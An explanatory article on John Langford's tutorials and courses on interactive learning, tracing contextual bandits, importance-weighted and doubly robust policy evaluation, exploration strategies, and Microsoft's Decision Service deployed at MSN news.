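# John Langford's tutorials, courses and interviews on interactive learning

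## The first tutorials and the NYU course, 2009 to 2013

John Langford is a machine learning researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, which he joined in May 2012 after nearly six years at Yahoo! Research. In his online CV, he says he aims to "solve AI" through machine learning, and he lists tutorials and classes going back to 2003. Many of those since 2009 address how a machine should learn when nobody can tell it the right answer and it finds out only how well its own choice went.

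Ordinary supervised learning avoids that problem. People supply examples labelled with the right answer, such as a photograph labelled "cat", and a program fits a rule to them. If the rule also works on photographs that nobody has labelled, it generalizes. In reinforcement learning, the program gets no answers. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its choices to earn more. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. Because it receives rewards only for actions it has taken, it sometimes has to explore, which means picking actions that do not look best to learn what they are worth.

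Langford calls all of this interactive learning, his broad term for learning in which the learner's choices affect what data it receives. On his research page, *Interactive Machine Learning*, he includes parts of reinforcement learning and active learning, the subject of his 2009 tutorial, under that heading.

### The contextual bandit

Most of his teaching rests on one small problem, which repeats the same round over and over. Langford (2018) used a news site as the example:

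1. A context arrives. Here it is the reader's history and the stories available.
2. The learner picks one action, which means it selects one story to show.
3. The learner sees the reward of that action: a click or no click.

Langford (2017) used a clinic to illustrate the same round in *Exploration for Evaluation and Optimization*, a set of class slides from the previous year. A patient comes in with symptoms, a medical history and test results, the doctor chooses a treatment, and the patient responds to it. The doctor wants a policy for fitting treatments to individual patients.

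The problem is difficult because the third step gives feedback only on the chosen action. If a site has five stories and a reader does not click on the one she is shown, nobody learns whether she would have clicked on any of the other four. Likewise, the doctor never sees how this patient would have done on the other drug. In supervised learning, one label is enough to judge every possible answer without trying each one. If the photograph shows a cat, then "dog" and "horse" are wrong.

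Langford and Tong Zhang, a statistician then at Rutgers University, named this problem the contextual bandit in 2007. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler must find the best of several machines by playing them. In *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, Langford and Zhang let the gambler see some information before each pull. In their definition, each round draws a context *x* and a list of rewards *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ, one for each of *k* actions, from a fixed probability distribution. The learner sees *x*, picks an action *a*, and then sees only that action's reward, *r*ₐ, a number between 0 and 1. The learner aims to collect about as much reward as the best policy in a given set would have collected.

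They had a commercial problem in mind, matching adverts to web pages, and simplified it to one advert per page. They said they added the context because situations with no information to go on are rare in practice.

Langford and Zhang's 2007 name, contextual bandits, was a new one for an existing setting. They noted that others had called the problem associative reinforcement learning, and the conference lists their paper as *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandits with Side Information*. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), which Langford co-wrote at Yahoo!, adds the names "bandits with covariate" and "bandits with expert advice". In *ICML 2017 Tutorial on Real World Interactive Learning*, Agarwal and Langford (2017) credited the 2007 name to Langford, as a label for "a tractable subset of reinforcement learning".

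Two assumptions make the subset tractable, namely that every round comes from the same distribution and that no action affects any later round. Both are approximations, and the second is less accurate for the clinic than for the news site. A drug given today changes the patient who returns next month, whereas a dull headline mostly just loses one click, though enough of them may drive a reader away. So the model fits best where most of an action's effect shows up at once.

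### Active learning, 2009

In *Explorations of Exploration*, an early post on his blog, Langford called exploration one of the big unsolved problems of machine learning and argued that none of the models researchers had analysed applied to typical real problems. The standard guarantees for reinforcement learning rested on assumptions that are often false in applications. They covered only small numbers of states, and they ensured good behaviour only after the learner had suffered "the possibly catastrophic consequences of exploration". Bandit theory showed how to compete with the best single fixed action, which is not much use when the best action differs from reader to reader. Still, he thought many of the pieces of a solution already existed. Active learning dealt with generalization, and reinforcement learning with choices that influence what one can later learn. People had told him that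 exploration was too hard, but he was still hopeful of progress.

Langford taught active learning first, in a June 2009 tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with Sanjoy Dasgupta of the University of California, San Diego. In active learning, people or laboratory tests still provide the labels, but the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. The motive is cost, since documents, speech samples and images are plentiful and cheap, while labels can be expensive (Dasgupta and Langford, 2009, *A tutorial on active learning*, opening slides). The tutorial's description gives an example in which each label requires a biological experiment (Dasgupta and Langford, 2009, *Active Learning Tutorial, ICML 2009*).

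A simple case shows how large the saving can be. If 1,000 samples are ordered by concentration and a test turns positive above some unknown threshold, testing them all takes 1,000 experiments. A learner that tests the middle sample, discards the half that the result settles, and repeats will find the threshold in ten. But this method depends heavily on accurate results, because one early error sends the search into the wrong half and no later test corrects it.

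That fragility was one of the tutorial's main concerns. A popular strategy was to request the "most informative" label, usually the one the program is least sure of, but Dasgupta and Langford objected that such strategies lack consistency. A consistent method settles on the best rule available to it as the data grow. A learner that requests labels only for examples it is unsure of collects a skewed sample, and it can settle on a worse rule because it never checks the region where it is confidently wrong. Dasgupta and Langford grouped the positive results under two approaches: searching through the possible rules, as with the threshold, and clustering the data so that one label can serve for a whole cluster. They called both "gross idealizations", and part of their outline covered cases where active learning does not help. Langford had worked on the noisy case himself. In 2006 he, Nina Balcan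 and Alina Beygelzimer showed that active learning is possible even when an adversary places the errors.

The recording, *Active Learning* (2009), has drawn about 50,000 views, more than twice as many as the tutorial he gave the following year.

### Learning through Exploration, 2010

An active learner chooses its questions and gets a full label in answer to each one. Langford's next tutorial covered learning without full labels. He and Alina Beygelzimer, then at IBM Research, gave it in the summer of 2010 at ICML and again at KDD, the main data mining conference. The recording, *Learning through Exploration* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2010), runs nearly two and a half hours.

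Their subject was the contextual bandit, and much of the written description explains how it relates to neighbouring fields. Beygelzimer and Langford (2010), in *ICML and KDD 2010 Tutorial on Learning Through Exploration*, took the ideas of a policy and policy evaluation from reinforcement learning. Bandit theory supplied the balance between exploring and using what one already knows, though they noted that traditional bandit algorithms cannot efficiently compete with a large set of policies and do not learn from records of past decisions. Supervised learning supplied generalization.

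The 2010 problem, the contextual bandit, is harder than supervised learning but not simply easier than full reinforcement learning. Beygelzimer and Langford called it "incomparable" to the usual kind of reinforcement learning problem, the Markov decision process, in which actions move the learner between listed states. There an action may pay off only many steps later, and the learner has to work out which of its earlier moves deserves the credit. The contextual bandit removes that difficulty, since each reward belongs to the action just taken, but it makes generalization harder. In a Markov decision process with a short list of states, the learner can come back to the same state many times and keep a tally. On a news site, hardly any two visitors share the same history, so the learner has to apply what it learned from one visitor to others who only resemble her.

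When he announced the tutorial in *The Good News on Exploration and Learning*, Langford was far more cheerful than in the earlier post. The statistician Dean Foster had once told him that the area was a research sinkhole. Langford now wrote that people would soon be able to attack these problems routinely, "in almost exactly the same sense" as supervised ones. They could build and reuse datasets, benchmark algorithms, and use existing supervised methods. He promised "the keys to the kingdom of solving shallow interactive learning problems", where "shallow" means that one action is followed by its reward, with no chain of consequences.

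The claim of near-equality with supervised learning is more accurate for the tools than for the amount of data needed. If a site picks among ten stories at random, only about one record in ten shows the result of the choice a given policy would have made. The year before, Beygelzimer and Langford had proved a lower bound that, according to Langford's research page, suggests the problem is "fundamentally harder" than ordinary classification. More data can make up the difference, and a large web company had plenty of it.

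### Learning to Interact, 2013

In December 2013 Langford, by then at Microsoft, gave his next tutorial on the subject by himself at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. He complained that most learning algorithms were not designed for a world that they themselves change. *Learning to Interact* (Langford, 2013) illustrates the problem with an advertising example that he called "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A system recommends an advert highly, so the advert gets a prominent place. This brings clicks, which lead the system to recommend the advert highly again.

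The loop can hide a better advert. Suppose a page has a top slot and a lower slot, and people click more on whatever is on top. Advert A gets clicks from 10% of visitors in the top slot and 2% in the lower one. Advert B is better in both places, at 12% and 3%, but the system happens to start with A on top. After a million visits, A has 100,000 clicks and B has 30,000. A program that learns from click counts would rate A more than three times as good as B and keep it on top. Another hundred million visits would increase the program's certainty without correcting its mistake.

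An engineer might try to fix this by telling the program which slot each advert was in. That helps if B has sometimes been on top. Otherwise, the records contain nothing about B in that position, and the program can only extrapolate. As Beygelzimer (2015) said in *Learning through exploration*, a later talk under the old title, "if a choice is not explored, we can't optimize for it".

Langford's remedy was controlled exploration. In the example, the site could flip a coin on one visit in twenty to decide which advert goes on top. Out of a million visits, 50,000 would be random, with each advert on top in about 25,000. B would get about 3,000 clicks and A about 2,500, which would reveal the mistake. With only 10,000 visits, the comparison would be 30 clicks against 25, which could easily be luck. So the site has to explore enough to tell the adverts apart, but it loses clicks whenever it puts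 a worse advert on top.

This is why the tutorial's abstract emphasizes reusing data. Langford said that the right techniques could "exponentially reduce" the exploration required and let people test many policies offline, on recorded data. The traffic a site needs grows with the number of candidate policies if it tests each in its own live trial, but only with the logarithm of that number if it records random choices once and uses the same records to evaluate them all, at least in the worst-case analysis that he and Zhang had published in 2007. This reduction depends on recording the data properly.

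He described the subject as causality. Asking whether B would have earned more clicks on top means asking what would have happened under a different action. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim were giving a general tutorial on causality at the same conference, and in *NIPS tutorials and Vowpal Wabbit 7.4* Langford recommended going to both. He wrote that theirs would cover the general concepts and his would be about "total mastery of the simplest nontrivial case, including code". The same post announced a new release of Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source learning program he had started at Yahoo!.

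### The courses at NYU and Cornell Tech

In the spring of 2013, Langford taught a full course at New York University, "Big Data, Large Scale Machine Learning", with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and director of the university's new Center for Data Science. The course covered how to make prediction work on datasets with very many examples, features and classes, and it assumed that students had taken a first course in machine learning. Ball (2013), writing for the Center, described it as a prototype for a required course in the master's degree that NYU was to launch that autumn. Langford told her that good research "should be the kind of thing you teach", and that his job in industry let him bring students tools they would not otherwise find in a university.

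Interactive learning, Langford's own subject, took up the last three of the eleven entries in the online lecture list for *Big Data, Large Scale Machine Learning* (Langford and LeCun, 2013). The first eight are mostly about scale and representation. They include online learning, which updates a model one example at a time, boosted decision trees (a guest lecture by Zhang), feature learning, deep learning and hashing. In the last three, Léon Bottou, a colleague at Microsoft Research, lectured on how to place adverts, Langford on classic and advanced bandits, and Bottou again on counterfactual reasoning, the study of what would have happened under another choice. Bottou gave a longer version of his argument at UAI (2013), a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, where he used ad placement to teach the methods of causal inference.

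On average, about 25 people attended in person, and 400 regularly watched the recordings. In *The Large Scale Learning class notes*, Langford wrote that this was substantially more sustained interest than he had expected for an advanced class. He also released the source files of his slides for other lecturers to use or improve. NYU then changed its policy so that classroom videos could no longer show students, and the lectures were taken down.

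Langford partly replaced them four years later, in the spring of 2017, with a Monday class called Machine Learning the Future at Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in New York. He recorded it from his laptop and put the videos on YouTube. In *Machine Learning the Future Class*, he called it a follow-up "in some ways" to the earlier course. The new lectures updated the subjects that the two courses shared and added others. The schedule had no counterpart to LeCun's deep learning lectures.

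Six of the ten sessions that took place in Cornell Tech's *Machine Learning the Future* (2017) were on interactive learning, compared with three of eleven at NYU. The Cornell Tech course was meant to cover topics "broadly related to reinforcement learning". Three sessions in March covered contextual bandits and their extensions, and one in May covered active learning. Two more covered joint prediction, which treats a complicated output, such as the grammatical tags of a whole sentence, as a series of choices in which early ones affect later ones.

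The exercises moved students from supervised learning to contextual bandits. In late February they worked with a standard collection of Reuters news stories, each labeled by whether it belonged to a certain category. A week later, on 6 March, they got the same collection in contextual bandit form, where each story came with one randomly chosen answer and the result of that answer only. That day's lecture opened with the problem of evaluating a policy before anyone has deployed it.

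## The method he taught for learning from partial feedback

### The direct method

Deploying a policy is the surest way to find out how good it is. In his slides for the March lecture, Langford called this "Very Expensive!" and turned to the direct method, which is what most people would try instead. It uses past data to fit a model that predicts the reward of each action in each context. The policy then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The direct method needs only ordinary supervised learning.

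He showed how it fails with two contexts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The deployed policy always takes *a*₁ in *x*₁, which earns 0.8, and *a*₂ in *x*₂, which earns 0.2. The data contain nothing about the other two combinations, so the model guesses 0.5 for both. In *x*₁ the known 0.8 beats the guess, and the policy stays with *a*₁. In *x*₂ the guess beats the known 0.2, so the policy switches to *a*₁ and earns 0.3. Refitting the model to all three results gives this table:

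| | Action *a*₁ | Action *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Context *x*₁ | observed 0.8, predicted 0.8, true 0.8 | never observed, predicted 0.514, true 1 |
| Context *x*₂ | observed 0.3, predicted 0.3, true 0.3 | observed 0.2, predicted 0.014, true 0.2 |

The best action in *x*₁ is worth 1, but the model predicts 0.514, so the policy never tries it and nothing corrects the prediction. The policy chooses the action worth 0.8 instead and loses 0.2 every round in *x*₁. More data will not help, because all of it will be about that action. In *Reducing contextual bandits to supervised learning*, a talk on joint work with Langford, Daniel Hsu used almost the same table and noted that the average loss never shrinks towards zero.

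Langford drew three lessons from the example. The first is that generalization is insufficient, since the model extended what it had learned to the untried combination and got it wrong. The second is that exploration is required, so someone has to try *a*₂ in *x*₁ occasionally. The third is that errors are not exploration, because they don't reliably lead the policy to try every action worth trying. The wrong estimate of 0.5 led the policy to try something new in *x*₂, but in *x*₁ the mistake kept it from the one action it needed to try.

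### Importance weighting

His remedy starts with randomizing some choices and writing down the odds. Each record then holds four items: the context *x*, the action *a*, the reward *r*, and the probability *p* with which the system chose that action. From such records, Langford estimates the value of any policy π as

Value(π) = average of *r* · 1[π(*x*) = *a*] / *p*

The term in brackets equals 1 if π would have taken the recorded action and 0 if not, so matching records count 1/*p* times and the rest count as zero. If the system took an action one time in four, each matching record of that action counts four times, to make up for the three times the system did something else. In his bibliography Langford called this "an old technique, not sure where it was first used". Hsu traced it to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson.

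A one-line proof shows that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. For a fixed context and fixed rewards, the system takes each action *a* with probability *p*ₐ, so the expected value of the estimate is the sum over all actions of *p*ₐ · *r*ₐ · 1[π(*x*) = *a*] / *p*ₐ. The probabilities cancel, and the bracket removes every term except the reward of the action that π takes. The proof requires no assumptions about how rewards depend on context, but *p* must be above zero for the policy's action.

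In Langford's example, two actions have rewards of 0.5 and 1, and the system picks them with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. When it picks action 1, the estimates are 2 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. When it picks action 2, they are 0 and 4/3. None of these estimates is correct, and 2 is not a possible reward. But each action's estimate is correct on average, since 1/4 of 2 is 0.5 and 3/4 of 4/3 is 1.

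The estimate is noisy. Langford's bound puts its error on the order of 1/√(*T* · *p*ₘᵢₙ), where *T* is the number of records and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest probability that the system gave to the policy's action in any context. If that probability is 0.01, the error is about 0.1 with 10,000 records and about 0.01 with 1,000,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system took the policy's action in only about a hundred of the 10,000 records, so the estimate is roughly as good as one from a sample of a hundred.

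When rewards are rare, the typical error is smaller than this bound, but the average reward being estimated is also small. If the policy's true click rate is 5%, the standard error with 10,000 records is about 2.2 percentage points, nearly half the click rate. With a million records, it is 0.22 points.

### The doubly robust estimate

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two methods, using a form of estimate that statisticians had proposed in 1976. It takes a reward model r̂, possibly a bad one, and corrects it with the records:

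Value′(π) = average of { (*r* − r̂(*x*, *a*)) · 1[π(*x*) = *a*] / *p* + r̂(*x*, π(*x*)) }

The estimate starts from the model's prediction for the policy's action. If the system took that action, the formula adds the model's error multiplied by 1/*p*. In the example above, action 1 has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 1/4. If the model predicts 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.1/0.25 = 0.8 when the system takes action 1 and 0.4 when it does not. The average is still 0.5, but the individual estimates are 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 2 and 0, because 1/*p* multiplies only the model's error rather than the whole reward.

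The name refers to a different advantage, which matters when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Suppose the model overestimates the reward by Δ, and let δ = 1 − *p*/p̂, where p̂ is the recorded probability and *p* the true one. The action comes up with probability *p* but the formula divides by p̂, so the correction subtracts Δ · *p*/p̂ on average. That leaves a bias of Δ(1 − *p*/p̂), or Δδ. "The deviations multiply," Langford told the class, "so deviations < 1 means we win!" For example, if the model is off by 0.2 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by only 0.02. The direct method alone would be off by 0.2, and importance weighting alone, for a true reward of 0.5, by 0.05.

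Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine standard classification datasets, which they turned into contextual bandits by revealing the result of only one random answer per example. The direct method had a bias of between 0.063 and 0.281, while the bias of importance weighting and the doubly robust method never exceeded 0.007. The doubly robust estimate also usually had the smallest total error. On the two smallest datasets, with 336 and 214 examples, the direct method had less total error than importance weighting, because with so little data the noise in importance weighting caused more error than the direct method's bias.

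The gains were larger when they used the estimates to train classifiers. On one set of handwritten digits, the error rate of one training method fell from 64% with importance weighting to 9% with the doubly robust estimate. A longer version of the work, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), extends the method to policies that keep changing as they learn.

### Training a policy

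All this gives the value of one policy. To find the best of millions, Langford's approach was to turn the records into a problem that existing supervised software could already solve, called cost-sensitive classification. There each example comes with a cost for every possible answer, and the program looks for a classifier with the lowest average cost. A bandit record has the cost of one answer only, so Langford filled in the others:

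1. Fit a model of the rewards (or costs).
2. For each record, write down the model's prediction for every action, and add the doubly robust correction to the action the system took.
3. Train a cost-sensitive classifier on the completed rows.

One record from the class exercise began "1:1:0.5", followed by the words of a Reuters story. This meant the system had picked answer 1, at a cost of 1, with probability 0.5. If the model had predicted costs of 0.7 and 0.4 for the two answers, the completed row would contain 1.3 for answer 1 (0.7 + 0.3/0.5) and 0.4 for answer 2.

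On the Reuters collection RCV1, he reported the share of stories that each version got wrong, scoring each story before the program learned from it. The doubly robust version had a loss of 0.0460, the direct method, which he had criticized, had 0.0468, and importance weighting had 0.0511. The doubly robust version made eight fewer errors per 10,000 stories than the direct method, but the two ran at different learning rates.

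The explanation is probably that every recorded answer had been chosen at random, so the model had plenty of examples of both answers for every kind of story. The direct method fails badly when the policy that relies on it also collects its data, as in the two-context table. Langford's closing summary said that the method was "often used by people who don't know what they are doing", but also that it had "some value when used in conjunction with careful exploration", which the Reuters result supports.

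He also showed a shortcut called multitask regression, which he rated "Maybe best?" It fits one reward model, weighting each record by 1/*p*, and then takes the action with the best predicted reward. It matched the doubly robust method's loss of 0.0460 and needs the least computing, since each record changes the prediction for only one action.

### The covering strategy

The simplest way to explore is epsilon-greedy, which picks an action uniformly at random on a fixed share of rounds and follows the best current policy on the rest. Many of those random picks are actions that no sensible policy would take.

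In an interview for SuperDataScience's *Machine Learning Through Reinforcement & Contextual Bandits* (2019), Langford described a better method, which he called a covering strategy. The system trains several models, "maybe 99%" to earn reward and 1% to differ from each other's predictions. Each round, it picks one at random and takes the action that model recommends. If none of the good models recommend an action, the system does not try it. If they recommend different actions, it tries several of them. He said that researchers had long known that very good statistical performance was possible, but did not work out how to achieve it with a practical amount of computation until 2014.

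*Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014), which Langford co-wrote, measures performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy in a given set. With *K* actions, *N* policies and *T* rounds, the best possible regret grows as √(*KT* log *N*), while the regret bound for epsilon-greedy grows as *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring the other factors, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10,000.

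Older algorithms reached the √*T* rate by keeping a separate weight for every policy, which is infeasible for a large set. In 2011, Langford and others avoided this by using a classification program to search the set, but their algorithm needed on the order of *T*⁵ searches. They came to call their paper the "monster paper".

The 2014 algorithm puts weights on a modest number of policies and picks among them at random, with a little uniform exploration on top. The weights have to satisfy two conditions:

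- **Low regret.** The weighted average of the policies' estimated regret must be small.
- **Low variance.** For every policy in the set, take the probability *p* that the system gives to that policy's action, and average 1/*p* over past contexts. The result must stay below a limit.

The variance condition limits the same 1/*p* that makes importance weighting noisy, so the system can still estimate how well each policy would do. The limit is looser for policies that already look bad, because a rough estimate is enough to rule them out.

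To find the weights, the algorithm finds the policy that exceeds its variance limit by the most, gives it more weight, and repeats until no policy exceeds its limit. It can find each such policy with one call to the classification program if the estimated rewards include a small bonus for actions the system rarely takes. That bonus corresponds to the 1% in Langford's spoken version. The total number of calls grows as √(*KT*/log *N*). For ten actions, a million policies and a million rounds, that is about 850 calls, ignoring constants and smaller factors. In *The Contextual Bandits Problem*, a talk on the same algorithm, Robert Schapire said that most off-the-shelf classification methods could do this search.

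The experiment was much less substantial than the theory. On the Reuters stories, a simplified version called Online Cover made 5.3% errors, against 14.8% for epsilon-greedy and 5.1% for a supervised program that saw every right answer. (The class figures are lower partly because those programs also used pairs of words.) But Online Cover did best with a cover of only one policy, which has no others to differ from, so the test gave no evidence that covering itself helps. *Taming the Monster* attributes the result to the small, shrinking amount of uniform exploration.

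Others have since built on the idea. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) presents an algorithm that needs much less computation but assumes that one of the candidate reward models is correct, and *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) continues this work.

### How little exploration is enough

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) made a far larger comparison, using more than 500 classification datasets turned into contextual bandits by hiding the loss of every answer except the one the program chose. RegCB performed best overall. It estimates a range of plausible losses for each action and chooses the action whose range has the lowest minimum.

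A greedy method, which always takes the action with the best prediction and never explores on purpose, came close behind RegCB. It is essentially the direct method running live, and the direct method fails in Langford's table. Each method's score was its number of statistically significant wins minus its losses on 330 datasets that had not been used for choosing settings. Greedy trailed RegCB by 7, but beat a version of the covering strategy without uniform exploration by 10 and epsilon-greedy by 54.

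Bietti and colleagues suggested that variation in contexts produces exploration. Langford's table has only two contexts, and the policy can settle permanently on one action in each. With thousands of different users, the action predicted to be best varies from user to user, so even a greedy policy may end up trying most actions on someone. Nothing guarantees this, and Bietti and colleagues warned that greedy "can fail arbitrarily poorly" where deliberate exploration matters.

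The ranking also depended on the experimental setup. When they coded costs as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0, greedy fell 64 behind RegCB and 17 behind the covering method. When they tuned every method separately for each dataset, covering came first under the −1/0 coding, though it also had the most settings to tune. Of the 525 ordinary classification datasets, 404 had only two actions, which leaves little to explore. The more reliable finding is that uniform exploration usually hurt more than it helped.

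The comparison also supported Langford's "Maybe best?" for weighted regression, which beat the doubly robust estimate by a net 155 datasets with epsilon-greedy exploration. With the same exploration method, the doubly robust estimate also lost to plain importance weighting, by a net 63 datasets. It won with another exploration method, though, and the paper's general advice is to prefer it.

Exploring very little can also make a method's records less useful for evaluating other policies, which these scores don't measure. Bietti and colleagues used each method's records to estimate the loss of a policy that picks actions at random, whose true loss they knew. The estimates were good with the records from epsilon-greedy but poor with those from greedy, RegCB and the covering method, because those records contained too little data about the actions that the methods avoid.

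### Offline evaluation and A/B tests

Langford wanted teams to use good records in place of much of their live testing. In an A/B test, a company runs two versions of a system at the same time, each on a random share of its visitors. On a Microsoft Research podcast in 2019, he said that a team that has recorded the features, action, reward and probability can optimize its system without A/B tests, and that a minute of computing could replace a two-week trial. He still saw reasons to run A/B tests for safety.

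The statistical case is strong when there are many policies to compare, because one record can be used to evaluate every policy that would have taken the same action. Langford had described this saving in data in his 2013 tutorial. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, a paper on a Microsoft system that Langford helped build, that evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests.

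The advantage over separate live tests can disappear when there are few policies, because the error bound also depends on the smallest probability of any action. A site that picks at random among 30 stories on a third of its visits guarantees each story only a 0.011 probability of being shown, so in the worst case about one record in 90 is useful for evaluating a given policy. By these bounds, live tests would be more accurate for fewer than about 90 policies. Evaluating policies that mostly agree with the one already running takes much less data than this worst case, which helps with the routine tuning Langford had in mind.

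The method also depends on correct probabilities. Langford told Microsoft Research that companies' old data almost never include reliable ones, so his team preferred to record new data. New records can also be wrong, for instance when an editor overrides the system's choice and the log pairs the editor's story with the system's probability. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues simulated this error for 10% of the choices in a day's training data. The performance they estimated in training then differed from that on test data by a factor of three, whereas with correct records the two agreed to within 5%.

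The method also requires the world to stay much the same. When Agarwal, Bird and colleagues trained a policy on one day of news traffic and did not update it, it earned 73% as many clicks on the second day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% on the third. Langford has shown a similar decline in his slides under the words "The world changes!" This decline measures how fast a policy goes out of date, not how wrong an offline estimate was. But an offline estimate has the same limit, because, as Langford said on the podcast, it shows how a policy would have done in the period the records come from.

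So his claim holds for a system that makes the same kind of decision many times a day, randomizes some of its choices, and retrains often. It is much weaker for a company that is choosing once between two designs, or whose records come from a system that barely explores.

His exception for safety is also sensible, because an offline estimate covers only the logged reward. A live test can show that a new version crashes, or that readers click more but come back less often. Before Microsoft's MSN news site adopted the system, its team ran an ordinary A/B test and looked at clicks, how often readers visited and how long they stayed.

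## The 2017 ICML tutorial, the case for interactive learning and the deployed systems

On 6 August 2017, a year and a half after MSN adopted the system, Langford and his Microsoft colleague Alekh Agarwal gave an afternoon tutorial at ICML in Sydney called Real World Interactive Learning. They wrote it for machine learning researchers who had not run into the practical problems of interactive learning, and for people in industry who wanted to use it. Langford's 2013 tutorial had been mostly theory, but this one was mainly about how to make things work, with theory as background. The slides covered motivation, algorithms and theory, followed by "War Stories", systems and other issues. Langford and Agarwal wanted participants to leave able to deploy a contextual bandit "in an hour".

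By 2017, Agarwal and Langford saw the surrounding system as the main difficulty. In the conference abstract for *Real World Interactive Learning* (2017), they wrote that there was plenty of theory but that success "requires a complete learning system" that handles exploration, data flow, logging and real-time updates. Because such a system keeps learning from its own choices, logging errors carry over into later models. Langford was still optimistic, and in his blog post *The Real World Interactive Learning Tutorial* (2017) he told data scientists that "we are crossing a threshold into easy use of interactive learning".

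### What labelers cannot know

Langford began a 2018 talk at Criteo, an online advertising company, with handwritten digits. Anyone who can read can label a picture of a 5, and the label is right for everybody. He then turned to news and asked whether Ukraine is interesting to him. It is, because his wife comes from there, but an editor could not know that. His browsing history would not have helped much either, he told SuperDataScience in 2019, because he had not looked at a story about Ukraine in a while. He had seen people train news recommenders on editors' labels. He said the editors had a good general sense of what might interest readers but could not tell whether a particular reader would want a particular article.

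In an article that Microsoft published after the tutorial, Agarwal and Langford made the same point with the example of an exercise app. If a company paid someone to label the best exercise for each user, the labeler would mostly be guessing, because the right answer may depend on how the user slept or whether she had a stressful commute. The company would also be ignoring information it already has about whether users accept or reject the app's suggestions.

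Langford also used the Ukraine example to argue against training policies in simulators. Reinforcement learning's best-known successes were in games, where a computer can play any number of rounds against itself. On the Microsoft Research podcast, he said that a simulator would never include information about his wife, so a policy trained in one could not learn to show him the story.

A deployed system can learn a reader's interests indirectly. At MSN, the context for a logged-in reader includes the kinds of stories he has clicked on before. Suppose the system randomly picks a Ukraine story for him and he clicks on it. The click becomes part of his history. If other readers with similar histories tend to click on Ukraine stories, the system will start showing him more of them. This works only if the features distinguish Ukraine from foreign news in general and he visits often enough for the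 random story to come up.

The argument also applies to decisions that don't depend on taste. Langford told SuperDataScience about cloud operators whose virtual machines (the software computers they rent out) stop responding. An operator can restart the machine immediately or wait a minute or two. Waiting causes less trouble if the machine recovers, but after an immediate restart, nobody can tell whether waiting would have been better.

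He also argued from cost, writing on the Criteo slides, "Use free interaction data rather than expensive labels." Nobody has to pay a labeler for interaction data, though a site loses some clicks by showing random stories. The data also stay current because new clicks come in all the time. The MSN policy that went without updates was getting less than half as many clicks as a fresh one by its third day. Editors' labels would go stale too, and someone would have to redo them.

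All this makes a strong case against using editors' labels for personalization, but a weaker one for exploration, because a site could train an ordinary supervised model on its own click logs, which are just as cheap and current. Langford's two-context table shows how this approach can fail, but the size of the problem varies from site to site, and the greedy method often did well in the 2018 comparison.

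### The "rightish" signal

A click is a poor measure of what a reader wants. A misleading headline can get more clicks than a good article, and a system that maximizes clicks will learn to favor it. Langford acknowledged this weakness on his Criteo slides. He gave multi-step reinforcement learning a plus for "Right Signal", but contextual bandits only a plus-or-minus for "Rightish Signal". This is probably because multi-step methods can use delayed rewards that are closer to the real goal, such as whether the reader is still visiting next month. A contextual bandit has to use a reward that is available soon after the choice.

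A lot depends on which reward a team picks. In the 2017 article, the exercise app's reward is whether the user follows its recommendation. That favours easy exercises, since more people will take a five-minute stroll than go for a long run. In the 2018 slides, a similar app's reward is the number of steps the user walks after getting its advice. This is closer to Langford's stated goal of healthy behaviour, though it leaves out exercise such as swimming.

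*A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016), the first version of the paper on the Microsoft system, notes that a team can change the reward after collecting data. If the records include reading time as well as clicks, the team can rescore the old data and train a new policy without collecting more. When clicks went up in MSN's A/B test, the number of sessions per user and the average session length held steady or rose. That is fairly good evidence that the system was not just finding clickbait, and editors still chose which stories it could pick from. But the main test lasted two weeks, which is too short to see whether readers eventually tire of a site.

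The objection rules the method out for some decisions. Microsoft's *Use cases for Personalizer*, a guide to the product that later grew out of this system, told customers to avoid using Personalizer to rank specific loan, financial and insurance offers. One reason was that some choices need years and information "beyond the click" before anyone can tell how good they were.

Langford later worked on the case where nobody can write down the reward. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), Tengyang Xie, Langford and two colleagues described a learner that sees only rich feedback, such as the signals from a person using a prosthetic arm. It has to work out which feedback means success while learning what to do. They proved that this is possible under certain assumptions, chiefly that the feedback depends only on whether the action succeeded. Reading time on a news site would break that assumption,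 because people spend longer on a long article whether or not they like it. The developers of Vowpal Wabbit have since added a version of the method for users who have no reward function.

### How the Decision Service works

The Microsoft system, known as the Decision Service, runs a loop of exploring, logging, learning and deploying. At MSN, one visit to the homepage went through it like this:

1. The site supplies the context, which is the reader's location and, if she is logged in, her age and reading history, along with features of the available stories. On 67% of visits the service follows its current policy for the top slot, and on 33% it picks a story at random. With 20 stories, the policy's favourite has a probability of 0.6865 and each of the others 0.0165.
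2. The service immediately saves the context, the chosen story and its probability under an ID for that visit.
3. The reader's browser reports any click separately, with the same ID. Ten minutes after the choice, the service joins the click, or its absence, to the saved record.
4. Vowpal Wabbit updates the model with the completed record and goes on to the next one.
5. Every five minutes, MSN's servers receive a new copy of the model. Langford later gave the interval as "five or 10 minutes".

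The outcome of a choice therefore takes about ten to fifteen minutes to affect what other readers see. Only what a reader does during the ten-minute wait can count as a reward, because the learner receives no data on later actions.

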